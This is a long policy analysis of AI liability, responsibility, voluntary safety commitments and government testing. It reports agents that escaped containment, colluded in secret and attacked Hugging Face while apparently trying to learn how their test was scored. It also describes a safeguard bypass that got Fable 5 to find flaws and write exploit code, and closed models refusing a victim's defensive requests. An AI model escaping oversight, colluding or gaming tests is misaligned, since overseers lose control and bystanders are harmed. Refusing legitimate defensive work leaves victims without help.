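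For a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favors holding developers strictly liable, up to a limit, and no one else liable. This would stop parties in the supply chain from suing one another. This rule seems better suited to an agent that escapes from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, than to a deliberate crime.

Probably no single principle covers every duty. Choosing whoever can prevent harm most cheaply is a good way to decide who should fix a model, but a poor way to decide who should judge whether the fix is good enough, because that party is often the company with the most to gain from approving it. That judgment needs democratic authority, and whoever advises on it needs knowledge and independence. Assigning responsibility to whoever profits seems most useful for harms that nobody could have prevented at a reasonable cost but that someone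 still has to pay for.

### The problem of many hands

All these principles assume that one can tell who did what. In a 1980 article, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson wrote that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He called this the problem of many hands. It is at least as bad when a model passes through several companies.

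The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish two versions of this problem. In a responsibility *void*, people's actions combine to cause a harm for which none of them is responsible. When responsibility is *fragmented*, people are responsible for different features of the harm. In the medicine example, the developer might be responsible for the wrong dose and the pharmacy for not having a pharmacist check it. Clear duties for each company can help with voids but may make fragmentation worse.

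Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, doesn't think that everyone in a large organization is excused just because many people contributed to an outcome. Thompson applies two ordinary tests to each person. The first is whether the person's act or omission helped to cause the outcome. The second is whether the person could have done otherwise, or acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance is no excuse if it was deliberate or negligent. An executive who rewards speed should expect some people to cut corners on safety, even without knowing who will do it or how.

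Thompson also rejects the excuse that "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If the excuse worked for one person, it would work for each of the others, and nobody would be responsible. AI companies make a similar argument when they say a rival would release a dangerous model anyway. The rival may exist, and that could affect which policy is best, but the company that releases the model is still responsible for doing so.

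Even so, the harm can be far greater than the individuals involved can fairly be blamed for. Thompson proposes naming people in advance whose job is to look for faults in the organization's design and correct them, or recommend corrections. If they neglect the job, everyone knows whom to blame, even if many others contributed to the disaster. He admits that this adds to the number of people involved.

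These overseers would need both independence and knowledge, which tend to conflict because people learn how an organization works by spending years inside it and making friends there. METR's social ties to AI companies are an example. Thompson's approach would therefore support giving embedded assessors a legal right to stay at the company, provided someone else pays them.

### Separating developers from deployers

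When several companies help build and use an AI system, the software industry proposes giving each one duties that match its role. BSA's *How Shared Responsibilities Keep AI Accountability Aligned With Innovation*, published in December 2025 by a trade group whose members include Microsoft, argues that the law should hold companies "accountable for what they can control." A developer can assess the risks of training a model, but a bank that uses the model to spot fraud knows more about how its own staff rely on it. Integrators, which build models into other software, have a third role. If the law blurs these roles, BSA argues, it may punish a company for something it didn't do and leave the responsible one unpunished.

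BSA accepts that both developers and deployers should have a duty of care, but opposes strict liability. It says that if a bakery undercooks its pies and customers get sick, nobody should sue the company that sold the eggs.

This argument is good when the deployer made the mistake. But a deployer often can't do much about a flaw inside a closed model, whereas a bakery can make almost any egg safe by cooking it properly. The Singapore roundtable discussed whether a model is more like a raw material or a manufactured component. Norhashim reports that the answer depends on how much the developer's design choices affect the final product, and on whether only the developer knows about the flaws. By that test, most closed frontier models look like components. A deployer that retrains a model on its own data takes on more responsibility.

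The largest companies play several roles at once, which is a common objection to separating roles and Beier and MacCarthy's reason for not doing so. But a law can attach duties to activities instead of companies, so that a company has the duties for each activity it carries out. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models works roughly like this. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) points out that a developer's duties under the code apply whether it builds the model into its own product or supplies it to someone else.

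A more serious objection is that a company can partly choose what it controls. If duties follow control, a developer has a reason to avoid monitoring how customers use its model and to write contracts that make safety the customer's job. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites Widder and Nafus, who interviewed engineers and found that dividing AI into modules can lead people to take responsibility only for their own component and ignore harm elsewhere.

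Deployers may also lack the information they need. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that a supplier may keep a risk confidential, not know that it has created one, or supply something that is dangerous only when combined with another company's technology. The paper would assign duties by each party's control, contribution, knowledge and capacity to prevent harm. This is fairer than using control alone but harder to apply, because the four criteria can point to different companies.

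Some companies fit none of the roles. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that AI agents often depend on tools from outside suppliers, such as a payment service, and that the EU's AI Act treats these suppliers as neither model providers nor system providers. Any list of roles will probably have such gaps, so it seems sensible to keep a general duty of care that also applies to companies outside the listed roles.

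### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to ask experts how to divide responsibility. It is a Delphi study, a survey in which people answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their answers. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and its lead researchers are at MIT and the University of Queensland.

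The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025. In October they saw how the whole group had answered, with anonymous comments, and could revise their own ratings. They repeated this in November with the October results, and 214 of them finished all three rounds. The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to dangerous capabilities. The experts rated responsibility only for risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

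The definition of responsibility combined three things:

- Obligation: how far an actor should take the lead in addressing the risk.
- Capability: whether it has the skills and resources to do so.
- Causal influence: how far it causes or contributes to the harm.

The scale ran from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible"). Developers of general-purpose models got a median of 4 or 5 for nearly all 24 risks. "Governance actors", meaning governments, regulators and standards bodies, also got 4 or 5 for most of them. Deployers were rated moderately to highly responsible for many risks, while companies that supply computing power or data were generally rated lower. Users got at most a moderate rating, and people whom AI affects indirectly got 2 or 3 for most risks.

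The ratings for vulnerability were nearly the reverse. Users and people affected indirectly got 4 or 5 for almost every risk. Developers typically got 3 or 4, mainly because of lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations, and infrastructure suppliers mostly got 2. So the people with the most to lose are not the ones the experts expect to act. Saeri and colleagues point out that this split is normal in aviation and medicine, where regulation and liability give the responsible parties a reason to be careful. They consider such mechanisms new or missing for AI.

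The experts also put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if companies and governments carried on as they were. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With "pragmatic" precautions, they still put the chance at 10% or more for five risks.

The study provides decent evidence that AI risk specialists don't want to leave safety to users. It helps much less in choosing among the five positions, because a "governance actor" could be Congress, CAISI or a private standards body. An expert who wanted a federal license and one who wanted a FINRA for AI could both have given "governance actors" a 5.

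Universities were not a separate category either, so their low profile in the results is not evidence of whether they should check models. The omission is a little odd, since about 45% of the experts who named their type of employer worked at a university. Only nine worked for a frontier AI company and 12 for a government.

Because each rating combined obligation, capability and causal influence, nobody can tell which the experts had in mind. A government might get a 5 because it has a duty to protect the public, even if it lacks the skills to do so. The test for consensus was also fairly loose. At least 90% of ratings had to be within one point of the median, so with a median of 4, ratings of 3, 4 and 5 all counted. More than 60% also had to match the median exactly, according to the main text, but the figure in the supplement is 50%.

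Respondents may have been unusually worried, since people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk often are. About 79% of them came from Europe or North America. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and two of the many co-authors work there. The bank deploys AI, so it might favor a finding that developers are more responsible than deployers, but Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence the data or the analysis.

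The biggest problem is that a survey, however good its sampling, can't show what anyone *ought* to do. Saeri and colleagues themselves describe disagreement about responsibility as largely a matter of values. One expert compared AI to a knife, arguing that manufacturers would make only blunt knives if they were more responsible for knife crime than the criminals. Most of the group evidently disagreed, but that doesn't refute the argument. A better reply is that a developer, unlike a knife-maker, can often see how customers are using its product and refuse to help.

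### Two reports from the World Internet Conference

Two World Internet Conference reports, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), directly assign roles to governments, businesses and research institutions. The World Internet Conference is a Beijing-based organization that grew out of an annual meeting run by China's internet regulator. Both reports appeared on a public research archive in November 2026, though the first has a cover date of November 2025.

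Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge co-led both. The writing groups came mainly from Chinese research institutions and the conference itself. Contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Lenovo and the AI developer MiniMax, so some of the companies that would have duties helped describe them.

| Body | 2025 report | 2026 report |
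| --- | --- | --- |
| Governments | Primary responsibility for leading and regulating; test and certify high-risk systems | Set requirements for high-risk uses; coordinate emergencies; use safety records when buying AI |
| Businesses | Duties according to their place in the industrial chain; disclosure and audits | Duties according to their actual control; keep records, reduce risks and respond to incidents |
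| Research institutions | Independent tests, forecasts and policy advice | Develop methods and verify results; disclose uncertainty and conflicts of interest |

The 2025 report starts from public authority, while the newer one relies more on each party's control, access to information and ability to respond. Curiously, a Chinese-led group and an American software lobby both put a lot of weight on control. But the 2025 report also calls for governments to certify high-risk systems, and it warns that big technology companies could capture policy.

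The reports don't count as independent support for the Delphi study, because Ó hÉigeartaigh is also one of its many co-authors. They are also quite general. Neither gives legislatures a role separate from the rest of government, though that separate role is a large part of the American argument. In both reports, research institutions supply evidence, and governments and businesses decide what to do about it. The 2026 report found that only around a third of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for setting AI agents' permissions, assigning responsibility for them and tracing what they do.

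## Do companies keep safety promises that the law does not compel?

The experts in the Delphi study expect a lot from developers, but much of what American developers do about safety still depends on promises. The state frontier laws make some of these promises legally binding, mainly by requiring large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. The public has to trust companies to keep the rest, so their record of keeping promises matters.

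### The White House promises of 2023

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. These included promises to let outsiders test their models, protect model weights from theft, reward people who report flaws, and label AI-made images and sound. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence that the companies had kept these commitments by the end of 2024.

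The research team split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. Two members separately scored each company on each question, giving a point only if the company's own published documents contained enough evidence. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

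Companies scored highest on labeling images and sound, averaging 92%. That average is inflated because most companies that make no images or sound got full marks automatically, but the eight that do make them still averaged 84%, higher than the average for any other commitment. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 scoring zero. (The results section gives this average as 22.9%, but the company scores fit only the lower figure.) They also scored poorly on offering rewards for reporting flaws, averaging 34%.

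A zero means only that the researchers found no published evidence. Just one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company has a strong commercial reason to guard its weights, and it might guard them very well but say little about how, since the details could help a thief. So the 17% probably reflects a good deal of unreported security work as well as some neglect.

A point can also overstate what a company has done. Meta got one for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study also can't show whether the promises changed anything, because a company may have planned to do the same things anyway.

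The 53% is therefore roughly the share of promises that an outsider could confirm, not the share that companies kept. That is still a poor result for promises meant to earn public trust. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be more precise, fit each company's business and require a public progress report, perhaps after six months.

Some scores would probably be higher in 2026. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had testing agreements with what is now CAISI. Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed similar agreements in May. The September accord also provides for outside auditors, whereas nobody was assigned to check the 2023 promises.

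### What the safety frameworks commit anyone to

A company can break a safety promise only if the promise is fairly definite. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) examined the commitments in 12 developers' safety frameworks. It used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

Anthropic got the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A developer with the median score could have tripled it, to 54%, by copying the best practice among its peers on every criterion.

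All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They tended to use words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Most said they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". Several judged their risks relative to competitors' risks, which would allow standards to fall across the industry. Seven scored zero on internal audit. Some commitments had also become weaker between versions, with no clear explanation.

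These scores measure companies' documents rather than their conduct, and a company may be more careful than its framework requires. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that nuclear power is a demanding comparison for an industry that has managed these risks for only a few years.

Vague wording has become more of a problem since January 2026, when California's SB 53 made large developers liable to fines for violating their own frameworks. A company that promises only to "consider" a pause can hardly break that promise, so the law gives companies a reason to remove anything more definite. The European Union's code of practice partly avoids this by specifying what a framework must contain.

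Companies have changed their frameworks since the assessment. Anthropic, which scored highest, rewrote its framework in February 2026, and competition was a major reason.

### Why a company that means its promise may break it

A company pays for its own caution, but other people get much of the benefit. In an invented example, suppose two developers, A and B, could each spend three more months on safety before releasing a model. Waiting costs a company $3 billion in lost sales. Each company that waits makes a disaster less likely, which is worth $2 billion to A, $2 billion to B and $6 billion to everyone else.

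| Who waits (invented figures) | A's gain | B's gain | Everyone else's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | $1 billion | $1 billion | $12 billion |
| Only A | −$1 billion | $2 billion | $6 billion |
| Only B | $2 billion | −$1 billion | $6 billion |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Companies A and B would both be better off if both waited than if neither did. But each makes $1 billion more by going ahead, whatever the other does, so neither waits. This is a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) pointed out in July.

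A's managers may have been sincere when they promised to wait, and may have expected B to follow. If B doesn't, A loses $1 billion by keeping the promise, and probably some of its customers.

A penalty of more than $1 billion for breaking the promise to wait would make waiting the better choice for each company, whatever the other did. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, a thousandth of that. Alternatively, each company could promise to wait only if the other did. Neither would then gain by going ahead, because the other would go ahead too, but each would need a way to check whether the other was waiting.

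The example also suggests that companies will mostly keep promises that cost them little or help their business. In the White House study, all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also serves as advertising. A promise to hold back a model is much more expensive to keep. The White House commitments didn't include one, but Anthropic's policy did.

### Anthropic's change of promise

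Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, consisted largely of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards. Williams and Freund describe this in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* as a commitment to pause if the required safeguards weren't in place.

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the unconditional promise. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

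In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) said the old policy had partly worked. It had led the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic activated its stricter safeguards in May 2025. Within months of the first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. This is decent evidence that a voluntary promise can affect a company's behavior when the burden of keeping it is bearable.

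Other parts of the plan failed. Anthropic had hoped that governments and rivals would respond when a model crossed a danger threshold, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but that didn't prove they could help someone build a weapon. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Meanwhile, the federal government did little. Anthropic also concluded that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone, citing a RAND report that called the highest level of security "currently not possible".

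The policy gives competition as the main reason for the change: if one developer paused and the others didn't, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In the invented example, the public still gains when only A waits. Anthropic makes the stronger claim that a pause by one careful company could leave the world *less* safe. That could be true, but every developer can say the same about its rivals, and Thompson's objection to the "someone else would have done it" excuse applies to this claim.

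Anthropic now promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. If it is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will delay as needed until it has made a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such a case, it will delay as needed to match them. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which may be the most dangerous situation. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations.

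Anthropic also decides which models count as highly capable. A model can qualify if AI research drives progress at twice its earlier rate and further acceleration is likely. METR's November estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is close to that threshold, although METR measured something narrower. Anthropic revised the threshold in April and again in July, saying it had been difficult to define.

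Anthropic changed its promise before it had to pause, so strictly speaking it did not break it. It made the change openly, gave its reasons and kept a public log of the changes. The new policy also requires regular risk reports and, in some circumstances, outside review. But people valued the promise to pause because it was supposed to hold even when pausing hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew it as that situation seemed to be getting closer.

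A company can rewrite its own safety promise whenever it likes, without outside approval. In May 2025, the month it activated the stricter safeguards, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Its reasons may have been good. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some have concluded that no developer's safety commitments are worth anything, which goes too far given the safeguards Anthropic did build.

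### Amodei's call to slow down together

In June, Anthropic said that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so in a way that everyone could verify, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case it became necessary, Fortune (2026) reported. The signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone.

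On September 12 Amodei called for developers to start slowing down. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes his warning that in six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

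The main step that Amodei promised to take alone was to give outside evaluators employee-level access, which is useful but demands little of a company compared with delaying a model. Amodei treated slowing down as something for the industry to do together. The payoff table suggests that a company that sincerely wanted a slowdown would act roughly this way, though one would expect the same from a company that merely wanted to look responsible.

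The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei's argument would stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. A joint slowdown could protect the leading companies from competition. But after Amodei's essay, Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for a national law that would let the government block unsafe models, and Anthropic's own models would presumably be among the first to be examined.

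The accord that six companies signed later that month dealt with controls and audits, not with the pace of development.

### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

Competitors that agree to wait may break antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If rivals plainly agree to restrict output, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering its benefits. They judge most other cooperation under the "rule of reason", which asks whether an agreement does competition more harm than good. This is why Gavoor worries more about a joint delay than about a shared test.

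An agreement among AI companies to slow down may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected public safety as a defense for suppressing competition. AI companies might have to argue that a slowdown helps competition, perhaps because customers won't buy products they don't trust, but that argument seems weak.

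Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, worries that fear of an antitrust case may deter companies even from harmless cooperation, such as telling each other about accidents. Felstead suggests that Congress or the antitrust agencies clarify what companies may do. Possible forms of cooperation range from shared testing to an agreed pause when a model crosses a danger threshold.

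On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of their products. The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman then said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and a day later OpenAI's policy chief said that its work with the other two developers had begun weeks earlier. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the response as an acceptance. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

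These are only allegations, and rivals can say similar things in public without having made an agreement. Still, the suit shows the legal risk of conditional promises. Saying "We will pause if you do" might get companies out of the prisoner's dilemma, but a plaintiff could also quote it as evidence of an agreement.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Hanley and Rao call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though they thought guidance would help. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would reassure companies but would not stop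 private plaintiffs like the four consumers from suing.

A law that required every developer to wait would avoid most of the antitrust risk, because companies that obey a statute aren't conspiring with each other. It would also keep the companies it covered from gaining an advantage by going ahead while a rival waits. Developers in other countries could still refuse to slow down.

### Who found out about the Hugging Face break-in

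The July break-in tested a different sort of promise, that OpenAI would keep dangerous tests within its own systems and notice if anything got out. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) gives most of the dates.

| July 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Around July 9 | OpenAI's models begin to escape from their test environment |
| July 11–13 | The models attack Hugging Face, which detects and stops them |
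| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack, having suspected a frontier developer |
| July 18 or 19 | OpenAI finds evidence of the escape |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face had no control over the models and no part in the test, but it detected what they were doing and stopped it. OpenAI, which was running the models, apparently didn't know for nine or ten days that it had lost control of them. A duty to report would not have helped during that time, because a company can't report a problem it hasn't noticed.

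Other developers' safeguards made it harder for Hugging Face to defend itself. Closed American models refused some of its requests because analyzing an attack looks much like preparing one. The company turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers, according to *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026). So a developer that keeps its promise to block dangerous requests can leave a victim with less help.

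OpenAI went public within two or three days of learning about the incident, although the state frontier laws probably didn't require it to report the incident at all. Covino and colleagues note that these laws require little more than a summary even for incidents they cover. But OpenAI didn't have much to gain by staying quiet. Hugging Face had already published its account and gone to law enforcement, so someone might well have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway.

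Hugging Face could tell from its records that AI agents had attacked it, but not whose agents they were or what they were trying to do. OpenAI told the public that one of the models was unreleased and that the company had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test. OpenAI said the models were trying to cheat on the test.

In its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with each other and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers, so hiding the answers better would not have removed their motive. METR could hardly have found this out without OpenAI's cooperation, which OpenAI was free to refuse.

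Covino and colleagues say Congress should still ask what data the models accessed or kept, whether OpenAI had rules about when to warn a victim and whether it followed them, and how often its models try to get around containment in other tests. No federal law required OpenAI to report on models it used internally, so the answers depended largely on what the company chose to disclose.

### What companies did without being made to

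In 2026, developers took several safety steps that no AI safety law required, some of which must have been expensive. OpenAI disclosed the break-in, let METR investigate it and published conclusions that were often embarrassing. It also slowed work on its Astra model in August because of hacking risks and paused its frontier training in September. OpenAI and Anthropic later agreed to embedded assessors.

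The payoff table can account for this if the figures change after an accident. Suppose customers, investors and Congress are watching A, so waiting is worth $4 billion to A instead of $2 billion. A then gains $1 billion by waiting even if B goes ahead. OpenAI was in a similar position after July, when it had customers to reassure and an expected stock market listing.

If that explanation is right, voluntary caution will be strongest after a public scare and will fade as people forget it. People also can't put pressure on a company over an accident they haven't heard of, and California's suit alleges that OpenAI withheld details of other incidents from investigators. A law that made companies report such incidents would therefore strengthen voluntary caution as well as adding a legal duty.

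The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle how companies behave when caution is expensive and nobody is watching. Anthropic chose flexibility when it changed its policy, and this is the closest case to a test because the change concerned a future cost and followed no public accident.

### Klonick on the wrong fixes

Public alarm has its own risks. Klonick argues that OpenAI turned an apology into something like an advertisement by attributing the break-in to extraordinarily capable models. OpenAI also enrolled Hugging Face in a program that gives trusted users access to its defensive tools. Klonick uses the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about its own products.

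Klonick expects lawmakers who accept this story to want a kill switch, because that seems like the right answer to a machine that is too powerful. But Klonick sees more ordinary failures. A company turned off safeguards, contained a test badly and harmed a bystander, with no outside oversight and no clear liability. Klonick prefers compulsory incident reports, independent audits of containment, security standards for dangerous tests and liability for harm to third parties. A poor choice could last, because rules are hard to replace once companies have built their compliance around them. Klonick's example is website cookie notices, which survive although they do little good.

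The dates of the break-in support much of Klonick's argument. A kill switch would not have helped OpenAI for the first nine days, because nobody there knew there was anything to switch off. But the choice is less stark than Klonick suggests, because the AI Kill Switch Act would also require companies to report safety incidents. Klonick was also writing before METR published its investigation. If hundreds of supposedly isolated agents can find each other and join an attack, companies need better containment, but somebody also needs to find out what led the models to do it.

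## Can government judge AI competently and fairly?

The federal government has few people who could investigate a failure like the one at Hugging Face. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described CAISI in November as "tiny", with no permanent leader, and reported that it had stopped publishing its research.

### CAISI and its British counterpart

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to a letter in which House members (2026) asked for full funding of NIST's AI work. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST puts CAISI's base budget at $11 million and asks for $27 million. Britain's AI Security Institute does a similar job with much more money.

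| | CAISI | AI Security Institute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Budget | $11 million, with $27 million requested for 2027 | About £66 million a year in 2025, or roughly $88 million |
| Staff | Part of a NIST program with 93 posts; 34 more requested | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements, some covering versions with fewer safeguards | Voluntary agreements, including tests before release |
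| Published findings | Target of four evaluations in 2027, or eight with the extra money | A report in December 2025 drawing on tests of more than 30 models |

The British body's budget is about eight times CAISI's, though that money also pays for research grants. Their access to models differs much less. Both tested Fable 5's safeguards before its release in June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

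The British institute's 2025 report gave the public useful information about safeguards. The institute's testers had found a way around them in every model they tried, but doing so was getting harder. Finding a general method of extracting dangerous biological advice took about 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. CAISI's best-known public evaluations are of Chinese models such as DeepSeek's. These evaluations may be sound, but they don't help Americans judge the models most of them use.

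Pay is another problem. Most of the scientists in NIST's request would earn $143,913 or $169,279 a year, while Thomas estimated that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million. Some people will accept the lower salary because they believe in the work, but CAISI would have to keep finding them.

Defending American technology against foreign regulation is one of several duties that distract CAISI from testing. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed five priorities for CAISI, including the spread of AI through the economy and the adoption of American AI abroad. Of these, only the secure deployment of American AI is plainly about safety. The budget request sets aside $5 million for research and published evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values".

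### Why a good test is still a poor certificate

More money would not solve every problem with testing. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models. Benchmarks saturate, testers often report results without saying how uncertain they are, and models change after the test.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models answer nearly everything correctly. If two models score 98% and 99%, the test can hardly show which is more capable, and some of the remaining errors may come from badly written questions. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST launched a platform in July that uses exclusive data. Keeping the data exclusive should make it harder for developers to train their models on the answers, but the test can still become saturated.

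Even a fresh test produces an uncertain result. On Scale AI's DualChem, for example, models got roughly half of the 600 chemistry questions right. If the questions were a random sample of all the chemistry that matters, a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. Some models would therefore fall above or below a legal limit of 52% mostly by luck. The margin would be wider if scores also depended on how the tester worded the questions or which tools the model could use.

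Rare failures are harder to rule out by testing. Suppose an agency runs 300 independent tests and the model never does anything dangerous. By a standard statistical rule, the agency can be about 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below 1%. If people used the model for similar tasks a million times a day, there could still be nearly 10,000 failures daily. The agency could run far more tests, but they would have to resemble what users and attackers actually do.

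After a model is assessed, its developer may alter its safeguards, connect it to new tools or replace it. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose certifying a company's procedures and continuous monitoring instead of one version of a model, and they admit that early results deserve only provisional confidence. That seems sensible, but a company with good procedures can still produce a dangerous model, so a regulator would also need some power to act on a particular model.

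### The summer of 2026

The government used such a power in June, before it had agreed with anyone on how to judge the evidence.

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations for defensive work. Officials had made clear that this release would be the first test of Trump's June order, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

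Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to block access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

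The two sides gave different accounts of why this happened. Officials told Fox Business that the bypass gave users access to the more powerful model's full hacking abilities, and that Anthropic had not taken their concerns seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call gave no details and only asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that many weaker models could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

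Less than two weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request before a launch. OpenAI agreed, but complained that the limits kept its best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*). According to Tom's Hardware, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly phoned Sam Altman to warn against a public release without approval.

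On June 26 Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, but Fortune (2026) reported that the department did not mention any change for Fable 5 in its letter. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless programming requests.

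OpenAI announced a week later that it would release GPT-5.6 publicly on July 9. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given it a "green light" after tests by CAISI. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models.

OpenAI had good reason to treat the government's request as an order, even if the official was right that it was only advice, because the government had just taken a rival's best models off the market. An actual order would at least have given OpenAI something to challenge in court.

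### Was access to Fable an export?

Commerce relied on export control law. Its regulations let the department notify a company, in a confidential "is informed" letter, that a particular kind of export now requires a license. The department often uses such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

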